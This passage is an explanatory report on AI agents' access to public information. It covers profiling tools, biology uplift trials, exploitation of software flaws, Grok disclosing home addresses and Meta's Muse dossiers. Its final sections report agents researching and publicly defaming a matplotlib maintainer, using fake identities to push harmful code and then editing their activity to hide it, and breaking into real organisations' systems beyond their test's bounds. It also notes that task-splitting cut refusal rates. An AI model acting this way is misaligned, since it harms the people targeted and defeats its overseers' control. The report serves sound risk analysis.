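3. It shortens the page to the parts about the target, checks that they concern the right person, and examines any photographs for text and landmarks.
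4. It adds new facts to the profile, updates old ones and deletes those that the new evidence contradicts.
5. It draws conclusions that no single page states, notes what is missing, and starts again.

The loop lets the tool use each discovery in its next search. If the profile shows that someone studied computer science, the tool may look for an account on a site where programmers share code. The filter in the second step saves processing, because a short extract takes much less of it than a full page.

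The researchers tested the tool on 30 consenting first authors from a computer science conference and compared it with human experts. The table combines the average number of facts with the share that were correct.

| Investigator | Time per person | Correct facts | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 minutes | 89 | 7 |
| Tool with GPT-4.1 | 14 minutes | 80 | 21 |
| Tool with GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 65 | 5 |
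| Human experts | 18 minutes | 15 | 0 |

*Profiling for Pennies* advertises profiles with over 90% accuracy, within 10 minutes and for under $3. These figures are real but come from different runs. The cost is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took twice the advertised time. GPT-4o met the advertised time and accuracy, and it processed about 40% less text, so its cost was probably similar. Developers have since replaced these models with more capable ones.

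The tool found four to six times as many correct facts as the experts, but this is less impressive than it seems. The experts made no mistakes and may have written down only what they were sure of, and eighteen minutes is a short investigation.

Web access accounted for nearly all of the models' success. Without search, GPT-4o offered about four facts per person, none of them correct, even though the subjects were conference authors with fairly prominent public records. With ordinary web search, it offered between seven and eight, and 71% were correct. Giving an agent web access therefore seems to add a large risk for people whose names are known but who are not famous.

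Several models also refused less often when they could search. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70% of requests for a profile. The model's own research agent refused all 30 requests, but when the profiling tool divided the work into small steps, the model refused only 3% of the time.

### Who decided what was accurate

In the first experiment, people working for the researchers checked every fact by hand, about 8,000 for one version of the tool. They confirmed that each web address worked and led to a page about the right person, removed duplicates, and rejected vague entries. An outside checker can confirm that a woman won a prize in 2019 but not that she goes home to her parents at weekends, so the method works best for people with well-documented careers. The researchers chose academics partly for this reason, and describe them as a worst case for exposure.

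In a second experiment, 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations checked their own profiles. Using GPT-4.1, the tool took six minutes per person and found 68 facts that the volunteers validated, with an accuracy of 92%. The same model scored 79% in the first experiment. The tool may have done better on this group, but the change of judges could also explain the difference. Volunteers may generously accept a claim such as "enjoys hiking" that a checker would reject for lack of evidence, or they may know that a claim is true when no outsider can confirm it.

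Only 70% of the web addresses and 60% of the photographs in these profiles passed the check. So a profile can be mostly right about someone even when a good part of its evidence is broken, irrelevant or about somebody else.

Neither experiment measured what share of the discoverable facts the tool found, because nobody has a complete list of them. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) faces the same difficulty in less intrusive work. It tests an agent that writes dossiers on scholars and the influence of their research. It compares the agent's findings and those of human searchers with the combined findings of both, so a page that every search missed does not lower either score.

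One volunteer's case shows how the aggregated tier works. The person's homepage linked to a social media account about hobbies. Workday posts carried location tags from cafes near an office in one city, and weekend posts came from another city. The tool worked out the weekly journey and the location of the family home, then estimated the person's income from how often they ate at expensive restaurants. The volunteer confirmed the findings and was deeply shocked. A burglar would learn from this profile which days the person was away.

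The profiles also helped the people they described. Some volunteers stopped posting on risky sites or removed links between their accounts. The researchers used the profiles to help volunteers ask websites to erase particular pages, and got the originals and their copies removed. But all 30 volunteers felt the information was beyond their control, and 75% found something others had published without their consent.

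### Using a profile to persuade

A dossier causes most of its harm when someone acts on it. An attacker could use one for phishing, which means sending a message that tricks the recipient into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. People who have learned from general warnings to distrust a stranger's message about a parcel may be less suspicious of one that mentions their research, their employer and the conference they attended last week.

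*Profiling for Pennies* tested a milder form of persuasion. For each of the 30 volunteers, the researchers wrote ten job suggestions, ten product suggestions and ten titles for online posts. Half of each set was based on the tool's profile and half on a weaker source. Without knowing which was which, the volunteers picked the five from each set that they found most attractive, relevant or persuasive. If the profile made no difference, about half of their choices would be based on it.

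| Compared with | Jobs | Products | Titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the person | 90% | 87% | 87% |
| A model with web search | 83% | 87% | 93% |
| A model with web search and extended reasoning | 73% | 70% | 80% |

The profile won every comparison, but by the smallest margin against a model that could both search and reason. An ordinary chatbot could therefore supply part of what makes a message persuasive, and a specialised profiling tool adds more.

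The test shows that the profiles contained things people cared about, not just accurate but trivial facts. It doesn't show how often people would fall for a fraud. The volunteers were choosing what they liked and had no reason to suspect a trap, and a good job suggestion is useful to the person who gets it.

Security companies consider the whole chain practical. In *From LinkedIn to Tailored Attack in 30 Minutes*, Huq and Sancho argue that AI has automated open-source investigation, which used to be manual work, so an attacker now needs much less time, money and skill. They are researchers at Trend Micro, which sells protection against such attacks and benefits if customers worry about them. The 30 minutes in the title is the time needed to prepare an attack and doesn't show that the attack would succeed.

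### False entries among true ones

In the study by Paleka and colleagues, 97% of the volunteers found at least one error in their dossiers. Yet they rated the dossiers' accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, and in a closer check of 20 volunteers' dossiers, only about 3% of the claims were judged false and 2% impossible to settle.

These figures are compatible because the dossiers are long. If each claim has an independent 3% chance of being false, a dossier with 115 claims has a 97% chance of containing at least one error. A text of 12,800 words probably makes more claims than that. The volunteers may have missed some errors, or the errors may have clustered in certain dossiers.

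Errors are likely to be somewhat concentrated in particular dossiers, because one wrong match can produce many false statements. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* explains that the profile pages an agent selects determine which scholar its dossier describes, so a mistake there carries over to every publication, grant and summary. Even with an average error rate of 3%, a few people with common names could therefore have dossiers that are largely about somebody else. The volunteers were partly protected from this because the agent began with details that distinguished them from their namesakes.

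In its best-known mistake, the agent identified a family cat's Facebook page as the profile of a volunteer's sister. Another dossier falsely accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements, an accusation the volunteer thought could end someone's career. Volunteers or researchers assessed some of the false statements and judged 13% of those capable of causing serious harm, 爱范儿 reports.

Suppose a company orders dossiers on 1,000 job applicants, with 200 claims in each. At these rates, the dossiers would contain 6,000 false claims, about 780 of them seriously harmful. These numbers are only illustrative, because the two rates come from small samples of volunteers, but even a much lower rate would produce many damaging errors at this scale. A rejected applicant may never learn that a dossier existed.

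An overall accuracy score can make this worse. A recruiter who checks ten claims in a dossier with a 3% error rate has a 74% chance of finding all ten correct, and may then trust the rest. The true details also make the false ones more believable. An unsupported accusation of fraud is harder to dismiss when it follows an accurate account of someone's education, family and last three addresses.

Errors are also a problem for the argument from marginal risk, which is that an attacker could already read whatever the agent reads. The agent made up the claim that the volunteer had exaggerated their achievements, so nobody could have read it beforehand. False claims like this one add to the information about a person even when every page the agent opened was public.

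The tool's mistakes should be compared with those people make when they do the same research. Gossip and careless journalism ruin reputations too. In the test of conference authors, however, the human experts' facts all passed the check, while the tool averaged between 5 and 21 wrong facts per person. The experts reported far fewer facts, and a human who tried to compile a hundred in twenty minutes would surely make mistakes as well. But few people would try, so the labour of searching also used to protect people from such mistakes.

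## Trials on published technical knowledge

In May 1964, a nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, began what became known as the Nth Country Experiment. The United States had been the first country to build a nuclear weapon and the Soviet Union the second, and the laboratory wanted to know how hard it would be for the "nth" country. It hired young physicists who had just finished their PhDs and had no weapons experience, and asked them to design a militarily useful bomb from unclassified sources, with basic computing and technical support. Three people took part, but only two at a time, because one left and another took his place.

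The experiment ended in April 1967, after three person-years of work. According to a heavily redacted summary, the laboratory's weapons experts apparently judged the design credible.

This result supports the claim that dangerous knowledge is "already out there", since the physicists needed no secrets to produce a design. But it can't settle the general question. There was one team and no comparison group, and the team produced only a design on paper, whereas a country would also need nuclear material and a factory. The participants also had doctorates in physics and years to spend. The experiment didn't show that an ordinary reader could use the public knowledge, or how much faster the work would have gone with an expert assistant.

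### Adding a comparison group

Researchers now test the claim more directly by giving some people the internet and others the internet plus a language model, then comparing how well the groups do at a technical task. The difference, called uplift, is an experimental estimate of marginal risk. If public knowledge were as useful to a person as to a model, the groups should do equally well.

These trials vary whether people have access to AI, but not which pages the AI may read. Although they can show that people could not make practical use of some published knowledge without help, they can't show that keeping an agent off the relevant pages would restore that protection, because the model may have learnt the same material in training.

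The first well-known trials, from 2024, were fairly reassuring about the models they tested, which are now obsolete. Mouton, Lucas and Guest, of the research organisation RAND, had 36 people with varying expertise plan a hypothetical biological attack. Plans made with AI were not significantly better than those made with the internet alone, but the participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to help. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

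### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a US non-profit, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the web and the leading AI models, with the usual misuse filters switched off, and 76 to use only the web. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without a teacher. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

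Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the models provided no benefit beyond internet access alone. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Outside forecasters also overestimated completion. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, who predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it.

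The partial results favoured AI. The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but poor evidence that they had no effect.

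In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examine the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks. They dispute some people's interpretation of the result, that the main obstacle was hands-on skill, which is hard to learn from text. In one task, the original analysis recorded 56 people as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, so most appeared to have failed at the laboratory bench.

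Many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, including four whom the original analysis had already marked as wrong, and that another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people whose approach could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The others might not have succeeded as often with the right approach, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. But the recount shows that bad advice from the models contributed to the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

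Trials of this kind can quickly go out of date as new models come out. One of the trial's co-authors, in an account published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), estimates that it cost $1.9 million and notes that four new leading models came out while it was running. The results reflected the state of AI in mid-2025 and were already out of date when they appeared in February 2026.

### Trials by developers

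Few developers have published comparisons with an internet-only group. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a review of seven developers, credits only Anthropic with a human uplift trial, although OpenAI had run its GPT-4 study the year before. Anthropic gave participants, in groups of eight to ten, up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. It compared people using Claude with people who had only the internet, because the internet was the "most easily accessible alternative". The people with Claude did somewhat better, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

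Anthropic's later trials are more informative because they show how results change from one model to the next. The April 2026 system card (a developer's safety report on a model) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with PhD-level biologists who had no background in weapons. They had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. The procedure is already published, so the trial is close to a direct test of the claim that access to published knowledge is all anyone needs.

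Six people with only the internet wrote protocols that earned 37% of the available marks on average. Twelve people who also had Mythos Preview earned 64%. Graders also checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
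| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The trend is uneven, since people with Opus 4.6 did worse than those with the older Opus 4.5. The groups were small, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. The agent did about as well as the biologists who used the same model, so the biologists' expertise seems to have added little.

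No protocol was complete, and the best still had two critical failures. A protocol with four fatal mistakes is as useless as one with six to someone who follows it exactly as written, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that anyone can do something they couldn't do before. A higher score matters more to someone who can find and correct mistakes, because there are fewer left to fix.

Anthropic tried a different design in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5. Five three-person teams planned hypothetical catastrophes, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. In chemistry, non-experts with the model did significantly better than non-experts with only the internet.

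A harmless exercise in the same system card gives a better idea of how much work a model can save. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, designed a strategy to protect a crop from an imaginary disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. This is about 36 times as fast, but the graders' estimate is a weaker comparison than a group working without AI.

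When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, specialists did slightly better than non-specialists, but the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

### Why the results differ

The largest differences seem to depend on whether the task is written or practical. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a trial in which novices worked on eight sets of biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The Active Site trial also appeared in February 2026 and tested novices, but its laboratory work required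 manual skill that written answers do not.

Government tests in the UK found a similarly large effect on written work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This makes it harder to argue that a lack of hands-on skill will always stop a novice, but it does not by itself establish uplift, since five people in the Active Site trial succeeded with only the internet.

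Newer models also give better advice. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models now outperform PhD-level experts at writing protocols and working out why an experiment failed. Refusals also matter less than they did in RAND's 2024 study. In Zhang's trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

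Expertise can raise or lower the uplift a person gets from a model. Novices have the most to learn, but they are also the least able to notice when the model is wrong. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. People with some training might therefore gain more than either novices or leading experts, and a trial of novices could understate the risk from a capable student. Inexperience with AI may matter too. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine.

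Studies also differ in what their "internet" baseline includes. Hong and colleagues blocked the AI summaries that search engines now show, and Anthropic measures uplift against what people could do with 2023 tools. Both choices make sense for judging AI's overall effect, but a comparison with the chatbots people already use would show much less uplift.

### Notices about software flaws

Software security allows a closer test of the public-availability rule, because researchers can control what an agent reads. When someone finds a flaw in a program, a public notice usually describes it so that users can protect themselves. Attackers read the same notices, so they have the information too.

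In 2024, Fang and colleagues tested whether an agent could exploit 15 known security flaws with and without the notices describing them. An agent using GPT-4 exploited 87% of the flaws when given the notices, which were already public, and 7% without them.

Even so, blocking agents from reading the notices would achieve little, because a notice is often only a paragraph long and an attacker could paste it into the conversation. The model supplied the skill to turn the notice into a working attack, which the attacker lacked. In profiling, by contrast, the useful facts are scattered over pages that the user has not found and so cannot supply.

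Later researchers tested agents on many more published flaws. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) presents a system of cooperating agents that rebuilds the vulnerable software and demonstrates the flaw. The paper reports that the system succeeded with 428 of 841 flaws (51%), while even advanced models working alone could not complete the full process for any. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) covers 100 flaws in Linux. One of its two configurations reproduced 56 of them at an average cost of $4.00 per flaw attempted, and the other reproduced 47 at $4.70, which works out to about $7 and $10 per success.

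Agents did less well in other tests. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested the best three of 20 agents on 80 real flaws. They did well with simple software components but consistently failed when a flaw involved several connected systems and a login. In *ReproBench* (2026), agents had to obtain the affected software and get it running themselves. Five models each had three tries at each of 30 flaws, and only 11 of the 150 combinations of model and flaw (7%) came close to a full reproduction on the real software. Setting up a realistic target therefore seems to be a large part of the difficulty. An attacker can skip some of that work by targeting a system that is already running, but must then deal with its defences.

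### How many flaws attackers use

The share of published flaws that attackers exploit has not risen much so far, although one might expect it to if an agent can turn many notices into working attacks for $10 or less. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the number of flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Clubic, a French technology site, reported that month that this was more than twice the total for 2025, but that the share attackers exploited had stayed near 1.4%. The figures came from the security company VulnCheck.

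Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Microsoft's October release covered 1,415 flaws, of which attackers had exploited one. This is good evidence that the ability to exploit a flaw is not what limits most attacks. An attacker needs only one way into a system, so thousands of additional flaws may be of no use. Many are also obscure mistakes that AI has found in old code.

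But a steady share of a growing total means a growing number of exploited flaws. At 1.4%, there would be 700 exploited flaws among 50,000 and 1,400 among 100,000. Other counts show smaller increases, or none:

- Hinton cites researchers at the technology company Cisco, who found that published flaws had risen by 105% in a year while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws had risen by 37%.
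- Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Record. That is a 67% higher monthly rate.
- VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, in line with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025.

Exploitation has therefore probably increased, though by less than the number of notices has. None of these figures isolates the effect of agents, because nobody can count the attacks that would have happened without agents. The figures also count flaws rather than victims, so a flaw that attackers used against ten thousand companies counts the same as one used against a single company.

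The share also does not measure how quickly attacks follow a notice. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to analyse notices and fixes to exploit known flaws sooner. If attackers cut their preparation from two weeks to two days, a company that takes a week to install a fix becomes vulnerable, even if attackers use no more flaws than before. But the company can also use an agent to read the same notice and check whether it is affected. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that a VulnCheck researcher thought that, as of July, AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

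Public material can also be worthless, as published attack code shows. VulnCheck's staff had reviewed more than 17,800 supposed exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) says the most common reason they reject an entry on the code-sharing site GitHub is that it contains no attack code. A list of everything public would therefore overstate what attackers can use.

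### When "already public" is a good answer

The public baseline is most accurate when attackers already have an item in usable form, or when the main obstacle is something a text cannot supply. Someone with a bomb design still needs nuclear material, and someone who reads a notice about an obscure flaw still needs a reason to attack it. Letting an agent read such items probably adds little risk.

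Public availability fails as a safe limit when the obstacle is the work of finding, understanding and combining what others have published, because language models are particularly good at that. The biologists in Anthropic's trial could all look up the same virology procedure, but those with a model wrote much better protocols. For this kind of work, public access to the literature is a poor guide to how many people could use it.

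Published knowledge is probably faster to put into practice in software than in biology. An agent can run an attack on a test system, see that it failed and try again within minutes. A biologist may wait days for a result and then not know which step went wrong.

In both fields, however, most of the added risk seems to come from the model's skill rather than from its access to published material. Limiting the help a model gives with dangerous tasks therefore addresses the risk more directly than limiting what an agent may read.

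## What deployed assistants and agents have done with public access

Experiments show what agents can do when researchers ask them to. Outcomes in ordinary use also depend on how companies set up their products and on what agents do without being asked. The evidence from deployed systems is less systematic, and much of it comes from news reports, one man's complaint, and organisations' accounts of their own failures.

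### Home addresses on request

In December 2025, journalists at the technology site Futurism gave 33 names to the free web version of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. None of the people were public figures, and the prompts were as short as a name and the word "address". Harrison Dupré reports the results in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*.

| What Grok returned | Names |
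|---|---|
| The person's current home address | 10 |
| A former address | 7 |
| A work address | 4 |
| Addresses and other details, but for somebody else | 12 |
| A refusal | 1 |

The counts add up to 34, so at least one answer must fall into two categories. Grok often gave more than the journalists asked for, including phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' names and addresses.

At least some of these addresses were already on sale. Sherman (2026) points out in *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the US privacy group EPIC, that a data broker is named as the source of some of them in Futurism's screenshots. People-search companies copy public records, link them to names and sell the results, often for a few dollars or less. A stalker who already used such a site would have gained little from Grok except convenience.

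Harrison Dupré argues that people-search sites are crowded and hard to use, and that Grok was good at checking their results against social media, workplace websites and school records. But the journalists did not compare Grok with a person doing the same searches by hand, so their test can't measure how much risk Grok adds. Grok probably gave the most help to people who had never heard of these sites.

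As Sherman points out, data brokers had put paper records online before chatbots arrived, so a home address had already lost much of its practical obscurity. Grok removed some of the remaining work of finding one.

In about 19 of the 33 cases, Grok gave an old address or somebody else's details. An angry person who went to the address it gave would have been more likely to find a stranger there than the person they were looking for.

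The test was small, and Harrison Dupré does not explain how the journalists chose the names. Even with a random sample, 10 successes out of 33 would be consistent with a true rate of about 17% to 47%. xAI did not respond to Futurism. The results apply only to Grok as it was in December 2025, but they do show that a free product from a major company gave strangers the current addresses of private people with almost no resistance.

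ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests, citing privacy. They refused because of the kind of information requested, even though the addresses were for sale elsewhere. For such requests, their developers had already set a stricter limit than the public-availability rule.

The refusals were easy to get around, however. Gemini refused when Sherman asked for "someone's home address", but it named four people-search services when he asked where else to look. ChatGPT at first described only the types of source, but it named ten data brokers when he asked for them. Sherman never named a person he wanted to find, so a chatbot might have been more cautious with someone who did. He also concedes that an ordinary search engine would lead to the same companies. Such a refusal adds a step or two, which might stop someone acting on impulse but would hardly delay anyone else.

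### A page for everyone the user knows

In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can work through a user's email and Instagram account. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that Muse's internal instructions direct it to update dossiers every hour on the user and on the people the user has mentioned, many of whom do not use Muse. The dossiers cover how the user met each person, what they have in common, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in their social group.

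*Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that WIRED also examined the instructions and found that Muse keeps a page for each friend, relative and colleague, and for people the user follows. The page can include where someone lives, their job, their birthday and past conflicts. A section headed "Strengthening" suggests ways to improve the relationship. The instructions tell Muse to rely on evidence and to leave a gap rather than invent a detail.

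Muse differs from Grok in where its information comes from. TIME traces the dossiers to chats, messages and emails that Muse has read, and neither TIME nor Tech Times describes Muse searching the open web to fill in a page. The material is therefore mostly what ITIF calls private-but-available data, which the public-availability rule does not cover. The user must separately decide to connect the accounts that hold it.

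The user also makes that decision for other people. Meta told TIME that each person controls their own Muse and can tell it to forget things, but a friend who appears in the dossier has no such control. Permissions likewise protect only the user who sets them. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period, and that Muse asks for approval before more sensitive actions.

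Muse also shows how persistence can become a default. In the swimming pool example, somebody had to decide to watch a page, whereas Muse runs 168 times a week without any request from the user. Suppose a woman mentions a job interview to a friend in March, an illness in June and an argument with her husband in September. The friend may have forgotten the first message by September, but a page about her could hold all three. TIME put the number of users at 4 million, so if each had pages on 50 people (an invented figure), there would be 200 million such pages.

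Public facts could make these pages more sensitive. If a page recorded that a friend had left her husband, and an agent then found her new address in an open register, the two together would reveal more than either alone. Checking whether the register was public would not detect that added sensitivity.

Both reports are based on instructions, which show what Meta told Muse to do but not how complete or accurate the pages are in practice. The reports are still fairly reliable about the instructions themselves, because Meta did not dispute TIME's findings and users can check the files on their own Muse's virtual machine, a dedicated computer in Meta's cloud.

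Meta says it keeps each user's data away from its advertising system and from other users' agents, although agents pass on general lessons after removing identifying details. The pages about friends and family would attract thieves. In *Meta's Muse Is Spying on All Your Friends and Family*, Wilkins (2026) cites reporting by 404 Media that Meta's engineers hurried to fix a serious flaw just before the launch and that many senior engineers consider a large breach inevitable. It is unclear whether that flaw would have exposed the pages. If thieves posted them on an open forum, a literal reading of the public-availability rule would allow every other agent to read them.

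### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Grok and Muse did what users asked or what their developer had instructed. The third premise, that the agent adds no new actor or action, is harder to defend when an agent starts investigating someone on its own.

In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal. The project required each new contribution to have a human who understood it, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners.

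The agent responded with a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent went through his code contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite, searched the web for personal information about him, and presented invented details as fact. It later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

The research that Shambaugh describes used publicly available material, and he had few secrets to find. He worries more about people with something to hide, such as someone who has used the same username on several sites and does not realise that an agent could connect the accounts.

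People immediately doubted that the agent had acted alone. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a commentary on the case, Willison (2026) thought it looked like something an agent of this type might do unaided, but added that its owner could easily have told it to. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, and nobody knew whose computer it was running on.

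The operator came forward anonymously some days later, and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* summarises their account. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They gave the agent very little guidance, and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. A file describing the agent's personality included instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down. The operator also rotated between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

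According to a copy of the operator's statement in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the operator had told the agent to blog frequently and, when it reported comments on its work, usually told it to respond without asking. These instructions made an attack possible even without an order to carry one out.

The operator's account is weak evidence, because the operator is anonymous, has a reputation to protect, and never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared. But Shambaugh, who had more reason than most to be suspicious, believes the agent probably wrote the post without being told to. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) uses more cautious wording and says the agent "allegedly" published it.

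If the operator's account is true, the case is a counterexample to the third premise. No attacker would otherwise have researched Shambaugh, because the operator was the only person involved and had no interest in him. If the operator secretly ordered the attack, then the operator was the attacker, and the agent only saved the operator some work. Shambaugh argues in a follow-up post that even this would be bad enough, since one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people.

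Keeping the agent away from public pages probably would not have helped much. An agent that contributes to open-source software has to read the project's discussions, and those already showed who had rejected its code and why. The attack depended more on the agent's freedom to publish without review. If the operator had reviewed each post before it was published, the agent could have had the same access to the web and done far less harm.

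The post persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where people had followed a link to its blog rather than to his own account. This is only his impression, but it suggests that an inaccurate attack can still damage someone.

A later episode supports giving agents more access. The news site Ars Technica published an article about the case with quotations that Shambaugh never wrote, and he reports that the site admitted an AI tool had produced them. His blog blocks AI agents, and he guesses that the tool could not open the page and made up plausible quotations instead. If he is right, blocking agents from a public page may have caused the false quotations.

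### Fake identities and real systems

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a more deliberate attempt to pressure a maintainer in July 2026. It had been testing seven models on cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks, across 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, across 10 of the runs, that went beyond the task and affected real people or organisations.

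In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It researched the maintainers and used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm, although it acknowledges that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

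Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, taking 17 of the 19 actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run out of 35. These rates are a weak guide to anything beyond these runs, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

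Both companies stressed that the tests did not reflect normal use, according to 1250 WHNZ's *AI Agents Use Fake Identities In Security Test, Target Real People* (2026). AISI makes the same point, and it is fair. The challenge was difficult, and an error in some prompts led agents to believe they could not solve it within the rules. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed, and nobody had told any of them to deceive people.

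Anthropic searched its own records and disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. The company found a fourth incident in August. In each test, the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target, but a configuration error had left internet access on.

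| Model | What it reached | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | It recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A public library of software packages, then a security company's database | It kept reasoning that it was in a simulation and carried on |
| An internal research model | An unrelated company's web application | It stopped after concluding that the company was real |
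| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Other organisations' systems | It broke in after failing to abandon its task |

The package Mythos 5 uploaded was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to the security company, whose login details the model then used. The model had not targeted that company and had no information that it existed.

Being reachable from the open internet did not make these systems public in the rule's sense, but some of what the agents used was public. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and found a page meant for developers that showed login details to anyone who opened it. The public-availability rule would let an agent read that page, just as it would let one read the clinic's spreadsheet in an unlocked folder, but it would not let the agent use the login details to get in.

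That distinction is clear in principle but hard to enforce with a simple network setting, because reading a page and submitting a stolen password are both requests to a website. A company that connects an agent to "the open web" usually enables both and relies on the agent to observe the distinction. AISI has decided to stop granting internet access by default in its cyber tests and to require a justification each time.

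In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a model failure, because the prompts had given the models false information. In September, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped in the original incident but usually continued when they reran it, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

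The company had an interest in a milder verdict, which makes the harsher one more credible. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. But many of those transcripts came from runs in which the agent couldn't reach the internet, so we can't infer from this search how often an agent with open access would misbehave.

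Newer models did better but were still unreliable. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

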